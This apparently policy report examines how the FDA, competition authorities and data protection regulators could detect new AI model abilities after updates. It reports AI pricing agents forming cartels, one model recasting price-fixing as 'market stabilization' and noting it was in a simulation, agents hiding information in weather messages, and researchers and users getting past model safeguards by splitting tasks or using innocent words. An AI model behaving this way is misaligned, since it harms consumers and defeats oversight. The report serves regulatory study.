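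Formal policy may take years. Covington compares the paper with the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, which led to an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. On a similar schedule, developers would release many generations of models before the FDA settled its rules for updating them.

**The risk grid's** two axes are how independently a function acts and how much harm could follow if a user relied on a wrong output. A function may provide information, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. In FDA examples reported by Innolitics, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting a dose of long-acting insulin ranks high, even though both only provide information. Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving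 treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk. It would also consider how a conversation might realistically develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions. This approach suits changing models better than the OCC's risk tiers for banks, because an update that makes a model more willing to give instructions would move the device up the grid even if its permissions stayed the same, though someone would still have to notice the new behaviour.

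The FDA has proposed ten benchmark elements, which are topics for testing a device before sale. The agency took the idea from the way medicine examines and licenses doctors. A maker would choose the elements that suit the device's purpose and risk, and set the pass marks in advance.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Slow escalation, false reassurance, sending too many or too few people to hospital |
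| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, drift in long conversations, needless refusals |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Use of current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, reaching a diagnosis too early |
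| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit errors, impossible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Clear language, empathy, pressure on the patient, excessive trust in the machine |
| Generality | Reliability | The same answer after repetition or rewording |
| Generality | Performance across groups | Differences by population, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agents | Carrying out tasks | Safe planning, recognising tool errors, human approval before irreversible steps |

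Most of these tests measure whether the device does its job well. The scope test is more useful for noticing a capability jump, because it checks what the device does when a user asks for something outside that job. It should show, for example, if an older version refused to calculate a dose and a new one complies. The agent test could reveal a new ability to act through other software. None of the ten tests would show that the model had become better at breaking into a hospital's network, except perhaps where the device itself had the tools to do it.

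The FDA would test the finished device as the maker intends to deploy it, not the general-purpose model alone. This is sensible because the instructions and filters around a model can change its behaviour a great deal. But the test could miss a new ability if a strong filter hid it until a user found a way around the filter.

Benchmarks can't establish how a device works with real patients, so the FDA would pair them with one or more kinds of clinical confirmation. A maker might run old patient records through the device, use actors as patients, or ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases. It might also run a prospective study, though the FDA doesn't expect one for every device. The last option is shadow deployment, in which the device processes live cases but the people providing care don't see its outputs. This would suit an update well because the maker could run the new version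 in shadow while the approved one continued to serve patients. The maker would need access to both versions at once, which a silent update to the underlying model does not allow.

**After approval**, the FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring:

- In re-benchmarking, the maker repeats the original tests, either on a schedule or after a change, and compares the results with the thresholds it set before approval.
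- In sample review, independent clinicians read a selection of real inputs and outputs.
- In drift monitoring, the maker watches for a gradual or sudden decline in performance.

Drift monitoring is the weakest of the three for this purpose, because it looks for declining performance and a capability jump is usually an improvement. Re-benchmarking detects only what the benchmark tests. Independent clinicians can notice changes the benchmark misses, but only if those changes appear in their sample. In Question 20, the FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervision. These systems could read every conversation, though the agency recognises that someone would have to evaluate them too, and a supervisor built on the same model as the device might share that model's faults.

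In Question 18, the agency asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, which may be its most consequential idea. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a premarket study captures one version at one time, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The argument is good for devices whose models change often. But Innolitics has a commercial interest, because it builds monitoring systems for clients, and monitoring cannot help patients who are harmed before it finds a problem. Lenz adds that the FDA's device centre has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

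The FDA is considering a range of controls for device changes in general, from a note in the device maker's files to FDA approval before the change goes live. In Question 22, it asks which changes makers could record only in their own files. In Question 24, it asks how makers using third-party models should detect and assess changes that could affect safety or effectiveness. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers, but neither would make the model's developer accountable to the FDA.

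### A confidential file from the developer

The FDA has proposed a confidential file for developers, which it calls a foundation model device master file. The agency already accepts master files from other suppliers. A device maker with the developer's permission could refer to the file in its own application.

The file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known limitations and failures, its healthcare test results, its guardrails and whether audit logs are available. It might also include a commitment to give notice of updates. Accepting the file would not mean that the FDA had approved the model, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe.

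A master file would give the FDA a regular channel to the developer, which bank supervisors mostly lack. Each device maker would need permission to refer to the file, so the FDA could also list the approved devices that rely on the same model and, if one maker reported a change, contact the others. The list would omit devices whose makers had not used the file, so it would help most if nearly all makers did.

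However, developers may see little reason to take part. In Question 25, the FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Some developers may want the extra customers, and Innolitics suggests a good file could distinguish a developer from its rivals. But a few device makers are a small market for a company with a billion users. A developer might also worry that detailed records of failures would interest the FTC.

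A file also becomes outdated unless the developer amends it. Under the rules for drugs, the holder of a drug master file must notify every company that relies on it when the information changes. The FDA could ask the same of model developers and require the notice to include results on abilities outside medicine. The current list of suggested contents centres on healthcare, so a file could be complete without covering the model's hacking ability.

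### What industry and doctors want

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. Commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include both device makers and model developers, supported the two-axis grid as a way to think about risk. It asked for objective criteria for placing a device on each axis, with worked examples, and warned against sharp boundaries that would tempt companies to design products to avoid a category. It also objected to treating a function as riskier merely because patients use it. For testing, it preferred measures of performance on specific tasks under the intended conditions to broad claims of "competency".

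The Chamber has a point about the word, since passing a set of tests does not make a model competent in the way a doctor is. But makers who test only the intended tasks are less likely to notice when an update adds an unintended one. A regulator worried about updates would want both task-specific tests and the scope test, even for a device with a narrow purpose.

According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, healthcare provider groups want technology companies to answer for the tools' safety and performance because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is fair to doctors, who don't have time to test models. It is less clear that a device maker is well equipped to evaluate a tool built on another company's model when it can't see the training data or the developer's tests. The AMA, the largest American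 doctors' association, called for oversight in proportion to risk.

Responding to a previous FDA request about monitoring, the device makers' trade group AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules already provided "robust mechanisms" and opposed duplicate or prescriptive requirements, MedTech Dive reported. In the winter of 2024–25, the American College of Radiology had disagreed with AdvaMed on the wider question of whether the FDA needed to update its pathways for generative AI, saying that it did (Al-Faruque (2025), *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). AdvaMed is right that makers already have to investigate problems and control their suppliers. But each maker still decides how often to look for unannounced changes, and monitoring costs money. An FDA minimum, such as a test of scope after every version change, would close that gap without dictating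 every detail.

### Health advice from general-purpose chatbots

Many people get medical advice from AI without using a medical device. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA doesn't currently review commercial chatbots, and that nearly a quarter of language-model users in one survey had used a model for mental health. Doctors now see patients who bring care plans or interpretations of their lab results from a chatbot, according to Medical Economics.

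Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter instructed OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 to stay within the FDA's criteria for decision support that is not a device, then presented clinical scenarios (*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, 2025). Both models kept to the criteria on preventive care, but in emergencies they readily gave specific, urgent directions that the criteria reserve for devices. Some of this advice was suitable for a bystander, and some only for a trained clinician. Both models are now old, but the experiment's method is still instructive because it showed that a written instruction did not keep either model within its legal category.

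More capable models don't necessarily give ordinary users better help. In a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford compared models alone with people who used them. Given ten medical scenarios, the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources it liked. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask users better questions. The result supports the FDA's plan to follow benchmarks with clinical confirmation, because a benchmark of the models alone would have suggested that people could use them safely.

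Other changes to medical answers can go unannounced. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put the same kinds of medical question to successive generations of language models and counted the answers that warned that the model was not a doctor. The share fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025. A device maker that re-benchmarked its product might have spotted this, but the FDA has no comparable duty to test chatbots. The agency could act against a chatbot if its developer marketed it for diagnosis or treatment, but a developer can avoid that by describing the product as general information.

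### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certify most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A device maker must tell its notified body about substantial changes it plans, and the body decides whether they need a new assessment. As in America, the duty falls on the device maker. Because it covers changes the maker plans, it is poorly suited to updates that another company makes to the underlying model.

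The EU's AI Act gives European device makers one advantage by requiring developers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them, and to keep the documents up to date. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, though many open-weight models are exempt. Developers must therefore disclose some of what the FDA would request through a voluntary file, but they disclose it to the device maker rather than the device regulator. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI products, which also allow for changes planned in advance, do not yet apply to medical devices.

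Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has been trying out rules with companies before writing them. In 2024 it started the AI Airlock, a trial programme in which makers and regulators work through a real product's problems together. The first group included a Philips tool that drafts the summary of a radiology report and a system from the company Newton's Tree that monitors AI tools in hospitals for drift. The Newton's Tree system is especially relevant to updates, because a hospital that monitors several devices could notice that all those using one model had changed in the same week. The Airlock can help regulators design a monitoring system, but it handles too few products at a time to monitor devices across the whole country.

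In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, whose recommendations are due in 2026 and are meant to inform a new framework. Britain already accepts the idea of change control plans. The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published shared principles for them in 2023. Under these principles a plan should be focused and bounded, so a plan to accept whatever a developer releases next would not satisfy them.

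### A triage tool that starts giving doses

In a hypothetical case, an American health system has an approved triage tool on its website. Patients describe their symptoms, and the tool advises them to stay at home, book an appointment or go to an emergency department. The device maker rents the underlying model from another company, which updates it without notice. The new version is better at pharmacology and more likely to give personal advice. The tool still sorts patients correctly, but when someone with diabetes mentions high blood sugar, it now also suggests a new insulin dose.

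The model's developer knows about the update and may have tests showing better medical reasoning, which it would count as progress. It probably doesn't know that a triage tool depends on the model or that the FDA approved the tool for a narrower purpose.

The device maker runs its triage cases every night, and the new version of the model passes them all. The maker would notice that the model had started giving dosing advice if its tests included requests for doses, or if a filter blocked any answer that contained one. Otherwise it relies on clinicians who review samples of conversations. If one conversation in 200 now includes dosing advice, reviewers who read 100 random conversations a month would have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one example in the first month, and reviewers who read 500 would have about a 92% chance. They could improve their chances without reading more conversations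 by choosing ones that mention a medicine.

Patients are unlikely to complain, because the advice looks like better service. A pharmacist or nurse might hear about the advice from a patient and tell the hospital, which might tell the maker. The FDA could well be the last to learn of the problem, through an injury report or from the maker after it finds the fault. If the maker corrects a device to reduce a risk to health, it generally has to report the correction to the FDA within 10 working days.

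The maker's quickest fix is to filter out dose recommendations or return to the earlier version of the model, if the developer still offers it. To keep the new feature, the maker would almost certainly need a new submission, because insulin dosing is a different and riskier use from triage. The maker could argue that it never intended the tool to recommend doses, but that defence becomes much weaker once it knows what the tool is doing and leaves it running.

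The FDA would have several measures available if the maker did too little:

| Measure | When the FDA can use it | What it would do here |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | An apparent breach of the law | Press the maker to explain and correct the tool, without binding force |
| Notification order | An unreasonable risk of substantial harm that other practicable measures would not remove | Make the maker warn doctors and patients |
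| Order to stop distribution and use, then possibly a recall | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Take the tool out of use, with a chance for the maker to be heard |
| Seizure or injunction | A breach of device law, with a court's approval | Stop the maker from supplying the tool |

The FDA seldom needs its mandatory recall power because manufacturers usually act when the agency asks. A software recall can be a correction made within hours, without users having to return the device.

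These measures apply to the companies that make, import or distribute the device. The legal definition of a device includes its components, so the FDA might argue that the model is a component and therefore covered. But its quality rules cover makers of finished devices, not component suppliers. A developer would also reply that it sells a general-purpose service. The agency could take the triage tool off the website the same day, but it would have to ask the developer to restore the old model. It would also have to find any other devices that received the same update, and without master files it might need to ask their makers one by one.

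## How competition authorities could spot new market behaviour by AI agents

A competition authority has no approval file that shows when a model has changed, but it can often see what companies charge. So it could notice some new model abilities by watching markets, even if no developer or seller reports them.

Two abilities matter most to competition authorities. A pricing agent, which sets a seller's prices by itself, might keep them high without being told to and without contacting rivals. A shopping agent, which recommends or buys products for a customer, might steer purchases towards a worse deal. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes four ways in which software could help sellers collude. Sellers may use it to carry out an explicit agreement, or pass confidential data through a shared pricing tool. Their programs may also react to one another so predictably that no seller gains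 by cutting prices. An advanced AI system told only to maximise profit may also learn to coordinate. This last route would be a new ability, whereas explicit agreements and data sharing are existing offences carried out with new tools.

### Experiments with pricing agents

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in charge of rival firms in a simulated market. In each of 300 rounds, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could leave notes for themselves but could not message each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

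Prices settled above the competitive level, which is the price at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, either of which an honest business owner could write. When the instructions repeated that profit came first, the firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist that owned both. When they added that a lower price usually sells more, prices rose less.

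To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices. An investigator with access to a seller's logs could look for similar notes. This would be more useful than questioning the model, since GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

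Older pricing programs had also colluded in experiments, but only after long and costly training. GPT-4 needed no such training, so part of the capability jump was wider access. Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have since adopted generative AI pricing tools.

Economists often measure the result with a collusion index:

**Collusion index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)**

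The index is zero when firms earn competitive profits and one when they earn monopoly profits. If firms would earn 10 under competition and 16 as a monopoly, and they actually earn 14, the index is (14 − 10) ÷ (16 − 10), or 0.67.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had pushed GPT-4 close to monopoly profits. The average profit was 27.19, or 0.43 on an index where competition (22.29) is 0 and monopoly (33.75) is 1. GPT-4 had scored about 0.55 even with the milder instructions. A more capable model can therefore collude less, so an authority can't use general test scores to predict this behaviour.

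*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared models from four developers in a market with four sellers. Each combination of models played 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Sellers' models | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
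| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT market had the lowest index and the highest price. Its sellers charged so much that they lost customers and made less profit. An authority that looked only at profits would have mistaken this for fierce competition, so it needs to check prices too. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with reasoning off or at its minimum, and the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

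### How far the results apply to real markets

These markets are very simple, with a few sellers, one product each and stable demand. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when sellers differ or their number grows. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents with long time horizons kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five.

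Markets with many sellers therefore seem much safer, but a variety of models is less reliable protection. Lee found no significant difference overall between markets where sellers used different models and markets where they all used the same one. When Gemini and Claude sellers competed with each other, they came closer to monopoly profits than sellers did when all of them used Gemini or all used Claude. Keppo and colleagues also found that pairing a large model with a smaller one left prices 21% above the competitive level.

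Prices can also depend on how a seller uses the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full price history and set a price every round. When they saw only summaries and updated their strategy every 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level. Testing the model alone would miss this difference, so an authority would need to test the seller's whole set-up, much as the FDA would want device makers to test the finished device.

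### Agents that can email their rivals

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which models manage competing vending machines and can email one another. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the simulation and raised the price of bottled water to $3. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the later Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but did so less than earlier models.

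Claude Fable 5 reversed that improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of business simulations other than the vending one, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. In five head-to-head runs of the vending simulation, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never accepted any.

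Fable 5 described price-fixing as illegal in its notes, but later in the same run it considered presenting a pricing deal as "market stabilization". It also recognised that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real shop. Cartels between agents may be short-lived. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that another model, Opus 5, joined or proposed price coordination and then broke 11 truces.

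This series is useful to a competition authority because Andon Labs runs similar tests on successive models and publishes the results. Collusion fell with one release and rose with another, so the authority would have to check each new model. In a real case, the emails would also be ordinary evidence of a cartel, but they may not stay readable. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents that were told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a message about the weather.

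### Finding a new pricing tool in price data

When agents don't communicate, prices may be the only public evidence. German petrol stations must report their price changes to a unit of the national competition authority. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used German petrol prices to work out which stations had adopted pricing software, which became widely available in 2017.

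The economists looked for sudden, lasting changes in each station's pricing behaviour, such as how often it adjusted its price and how quickly it responded to rivals. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software spread. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To isolate the software's effect, the economists used adoption decisions at brand headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

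Adopting pricing software raised margins only at petrol stations with local competitors. An early version of the study by Assad and colleagues put the increase at 9%. Where there were exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. Lower costs or better forecasting should have helped a single adopter too, so this suggests weaker competition. It is the best evidence here that the laboratory results matter in practice, although the software predates today's language models.

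An authority could look for breaks after model releases in the same way:

1. Collect frequent prices from many sellers, with their costs where possible.
2. Measure each seller's habits, including how often it changes prices and whether it matches rivals to the cent.
3. Date the breaks and compare them with the dates of model releases, updates and retirements.
4. Check whether sellers that use the changed model broke their habits more often than sellers that don't.

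The last step is essential because breaks have many other causes, such as a new owner, a tax change or a competitor opening nearby. Releases are also frequent. If developers together released 20 models a year and the authority counted any break within a week of a release as a match, nearly 40% of unrelated breaks would match by chance. Retirement dates would be a better test. When a developer withdraws an old version, all the sellers still using it must switch by the same day, even if they sell unrelated products such as hotel rooms and lawnmowers.

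Language models may also set prices in different patterns from petrol-pricing software. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, and after round 30, both kinds of seller rarely changed their prices. Real sellers' instructions will produce different prices, but an authority could look for unrelated sellers that suddenly share a pricing pattern. A change in that pattern might indicate an unannounced model update.

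The method is slow. Even with unusually good data, economists published the first petrol results about three years after the software spread. Keppo and colleagues say that language models have not been setting prices long enough to produce much public data. The collusion index is even harder to calculate outside a laboratory, because the authority must estimate what firms would earn under competition and under monopoly.

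### Shopping agents that steer purchases

The CMA is concerned that shopping agents may push customers towards more expensive or less suitable products that benefit a platform, according to The Register's *CMA warns AI agents may not be faithful servants*. An authority could check for this with test purchases, sending an agent the same requests every month, comparing its recommendations with all the products available, and looking for changes after an update.

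Test purchases would miss the subtler harm that honest recommendations can cause. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an honest assistant recommends the two best products for each customer. Some customers end up worse off than they would be without AI, even though their best option becomes cheaper. They are drawn to the other recommended product by its low price, and lose more in quality than they save. The assistant can also weaken price competition between sellers.

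The result is theoretical, and the effect depends on which products the platform carries. But it means an authority should also look at what customers bought and how much they paid, because an accurate recommendation doesn't guarantee a good purchase.

### What market studies record

Competition authorities have studied AI for several years, mostly to find out who controls it. In 2024 the CMA mapped more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the largest technology companies. A European Commission policy brief that year covered access to data, chips, cloud computing and skilled staff. The FTC's 2025 report on AI partnerships described investors' rights and developers' commitments to spend on cloud services. This work helps authorities judge market power, but none of the three studies was designed to track what successive versions of a model could do.

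Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* examines competition in the AI agents sector. *The Future of Agentic AI*, by the DRCF, a forum of four British digital regulators, warns that agents may learn to coordinate even if no one intended it. The CMA cites experiments by Fish and colleagues and work by Keppo and colleagues, and notes that researchers have not reached a consensus. It also says it is screening markets for algorithmic collusion, using its own AI tools among other methods.

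An earlier FTC study of personalised pricing may be a better template for tracking abilities. In 2024 the agency ordered eight companies to explain their pricing products and services, and found that those it examined had at least 250 clients. In a similar study, a competition authority could ask each supplier which model version its tool uses, when that version changed, and which clients received it. The authority could then match abrupt price changes to a model version.

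### High prices without an agreement

An authority might detect a rise in prices and still find no offence, because British, EU and American cartel laws generally require an agreement or other coordination between companies. Two sellers that independently rent the same model and tell it to maximise profit may not have coordinated.

Recent cases mostly concern shared data. In March 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. In July a US appeals court allowed a claim against Atlantic City casino hotels to proceed. The hotels allegedly fed private data on prices and occupancy into the same software and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time (何, *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*, 2026). In 2025 a different appeals court had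 rejected a claim about Las Vegas hotels' use of pricing software. Neither court decided how the law applies when separate agents learn from public prices alone to keep prices high.

The lack of an agreement limits authorities' power to punish coordination more than their ability to detect it. The CMA can remedy coordination through a market investigation without proving that companies reached an understanding. Germany's competition authority has had a similar power since 2023. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026) reports that, under European Commission guidelines of September 2026, shared pricing algorithms can help show that several companies jointly dominate a market. But those guidelines concern the exclusion of competitors, so they would not cover high prices alone.

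### Remedies

| Legal route | Must the authority prove coordination? | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Cartel case | Yes | Fines, up to 10% of turnover in Britain and the EU, and orders to stop |
| UK market investigation | No | Orders that change how companies price or share data |
| UK digital markets rules | No, but the company needs strategic market status | Conduct requirements for that company |
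| UK consumer law | No, but it must show unfair or misleading treatment | Fines and compensation |

British consumer law is the most direct response to harmful steering. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that the law treats an AI agent's conduct like a human's, and that the CMA can enforce it directly. A retailer could not excuse a misleading recommendation by blaming an update to the agent.

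The CMA suggests that sellers give pricing agents explicit instructions not to collude. The evidence that this works is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions affected GPT-5-mini's behaviour. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a written ban did not reduce collusion but an external enforcement mechanism did. Sellers should therefore test whether the instruction works, and repeat the test when the model changes.

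An authority could also restrict the data that agents receive. The fall from 22% to 7% that Keppo and colleagues found gives this some support, although they limited only one seller's data and a general restriction might work differently. Requiring competitors to use different models would be riskier, because some mixtures of models made collusion worse in Lee's experiment.

To catch secret agreements, the CMA offers leniency to companies that confess and rewards of up to £250,000 to informants. Both depend on someone knowing about the collusion, but a shopkeeper may not know that their AI agent has learned to avoid price wars.

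Market investigations can take 18 months or more, during which customers keep paying the higher price. If the price rise followed a model update, the authority could ask sellers to return to the earlier version in the meantime. Sellers that had broken no law could refuse, and those using a closed model could switch back only if its developer still offered that version.

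## How data protection authorities learn of new privacy risks

Using a model to work out who wrote an anonymous post leaves much less evidence for an authority than a rise in prices, which appears in market data, and the author of the post may never find out. Four abilities of general-purpose models matter most to data protection authorities: inferring private traits from ordinary text, identifying people in data stripped of names, working out where a photograph was taken, and making sexual images of real people.

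### From guessing traits to naming people

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could infer personal details that real Reddit users might not have stated in their comments. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the test. Human readers had labelled 520 profiles with eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status, and GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. The models worked 240 times as fast as human readers, at about a hundredth of the cost. Removing obvious identifiers from the text did not protect the users. However, the right answers came from human readers, so everything the models correctly inferred could also have been found by a patient person.

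A few traits can be enough to identify a person. Latanya Sweeney showed long ago that postcode, birth date and sex could single out 87% of Americans. Until recently, identifying the author of ordinary forum posts took a skilled investigator. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do it. The study used 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and links. An agent then searched the web for the person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest, for $1 to $4 a profile.

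The success rate would probably be lower for people who are hiding their identity, because people who link a forum account to LinkedIn are not. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but they expect the share of wrong names to stay low elsewhere. The agents named between 25% and 52% of the people in two smaller groups of Reddit users.

In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts against a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles, which let them measure each step separately. They set the system to name someone only when it would be right 99% of the time. An older statistical method found 0.1% of the matches. Searching with summaries written by a language model found 4.4%, and having a model reason about the best candidates raised this to 45.1%. A developer that improves a model's general reasoning may therefore also improve its ability to identify people, without intending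 to or testing for it.

General-purpose models can now also work out where a photograph was taken, which previously took specialised tools. In 2023 students at Stanford trained a program called PIGEON on street-level images, and more than 40% of its guesses were within 25 kilometres of the correct location. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a general-purpose model that could crop and enlarge a picture while reasoning about it. Within days, users posted examples of o3 naming the restaurant or street in a snapshot.

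### How anonymous data become personal again

The GDPR applies only to personal data, which means information about a person who has been or could be identified. Recital 26, part of the law's explanatory preamble, says that deciding whether someone could be identified must take into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used", including their cost, the time they take, the technology available and how it is developing. A new model that makes identification easier can therefore turn anonymous data into personal data, even if the data itself has not changed.

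In September 2025 the EU's highest court clarified whose ability to identify people determines whether data are personal. The case, EDPS v SRB, arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) holds that such data are not always personal for everyone, because a recipient may be unable to identify the people who commented. The SRB could identify them, so it had to inform them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them too.

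Under the ruling, access to a model can matter as much as its abilities. Data might be personal for a company with early access to a powerful model but anonymous for everyone else. When an open-weight model matches its abilities a few months later, the same data become personal for many more holders.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national authorities agree on how to read the GDPR, applied the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines require the likelihood of identification to be insignificant, though it need not be zero. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people and of gathering scattered public information about them. It advises data holders to leave a safety margin for such changes and warns them not to assume that nobody would bother to identify people. Data holders should also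 consider criminals who might do so, if there is evidence that they are likely to get the data.

If the likelihood of identifying people from anonymised data stops being insignificant, the data become personal again and the holder is accountable for what it does with them. A university or company could therefore acquire legal duties without anything changing in its own operations, and it has no fixed date for finding out, because the EDPB's draft guidelines describe periodic rechecking only as good practice. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

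A model can also contain personal data. In response to questions from the Irish authority, the EDPB (2024) said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract a person's data from its weights or obtain them by asking it questions. A developer's tests provide evidence only about the attacks it tried. A new extraction technique could therefore change the status of a model already in use, and every company running its own copy might find that it holds personal data.

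Lawmakers are renegotiating parts of the GDPR, including the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

### One data set before and after a jump

On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 scientists, after removing some identifying details. Within weeks, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published work, using ordinary AI tools. Li got past the tools' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues attempted 33 of the interviews without splitting the job. They judged that their agent had correctly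 named nine of the scientists, and that two more names it gave did not quite fit the transcripts. There is no official list of answers, so both results depend on the researchers' own checks.

The tools already existed when Anthropic released the interviews, so this data set was probably identifiable from the start. To see the effect of a capability jump, suppose a European university had published the same 33 interviews in 2022.

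| | 2022 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | An investigator reads each interview and searches for matching research | An agent does both |
| Time per interview | Hours | Minutes |
| Cost of trying all 33 | About $5,000, assuming three hours each at $50 an hour | $33 to $132 |
| Likely result | Perhaps a few names, if anyone pays for the search | Nine names, two doubtful ones and 22 blanks |
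| Likely legal status | Arguably anonymous | Personal data |

Even at the top price, each correct name would cost less than $15. The EDPB treats a whole data set as personal if some of the people in it are identifiable and the holder has not separated their records from the rest. The university would therefore need a legal basis for keeping all 33 interviews online. It could take them down, but other people might already have copies.

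The authority would have trouble noticing any of this. It has no list of anonymous data sets, because people who hold anonymous data have no duties under the GDPR. It would have to learn about the agents from published research, then work out which organisations had released similar material years ago.

### The Grok image-editing case

Making sexual images of real people is easier to notice because the images often become public. Users can reach Grok, the developer xAI's chatbot, through a separate app or the social network X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives a detailed history.

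Grok has been able to make images since August 2024. By about April 2025, X users could tell the @Grok account to edit a picture, and it would post the result in the same public thread. In July xAI introduced Grok Imagine, an image model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the network, including other people's. Users soon discovered that innocent words such as "paint" and "floss" got past the safeguards, and they published sexual images of women and children.

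The capability jump is therefore hard to date. The model improved in July, access widened in December, and users elicited more from the model through their choice of words. An authority that watched only for new models would have looked in July, five months before the harm became widespread.

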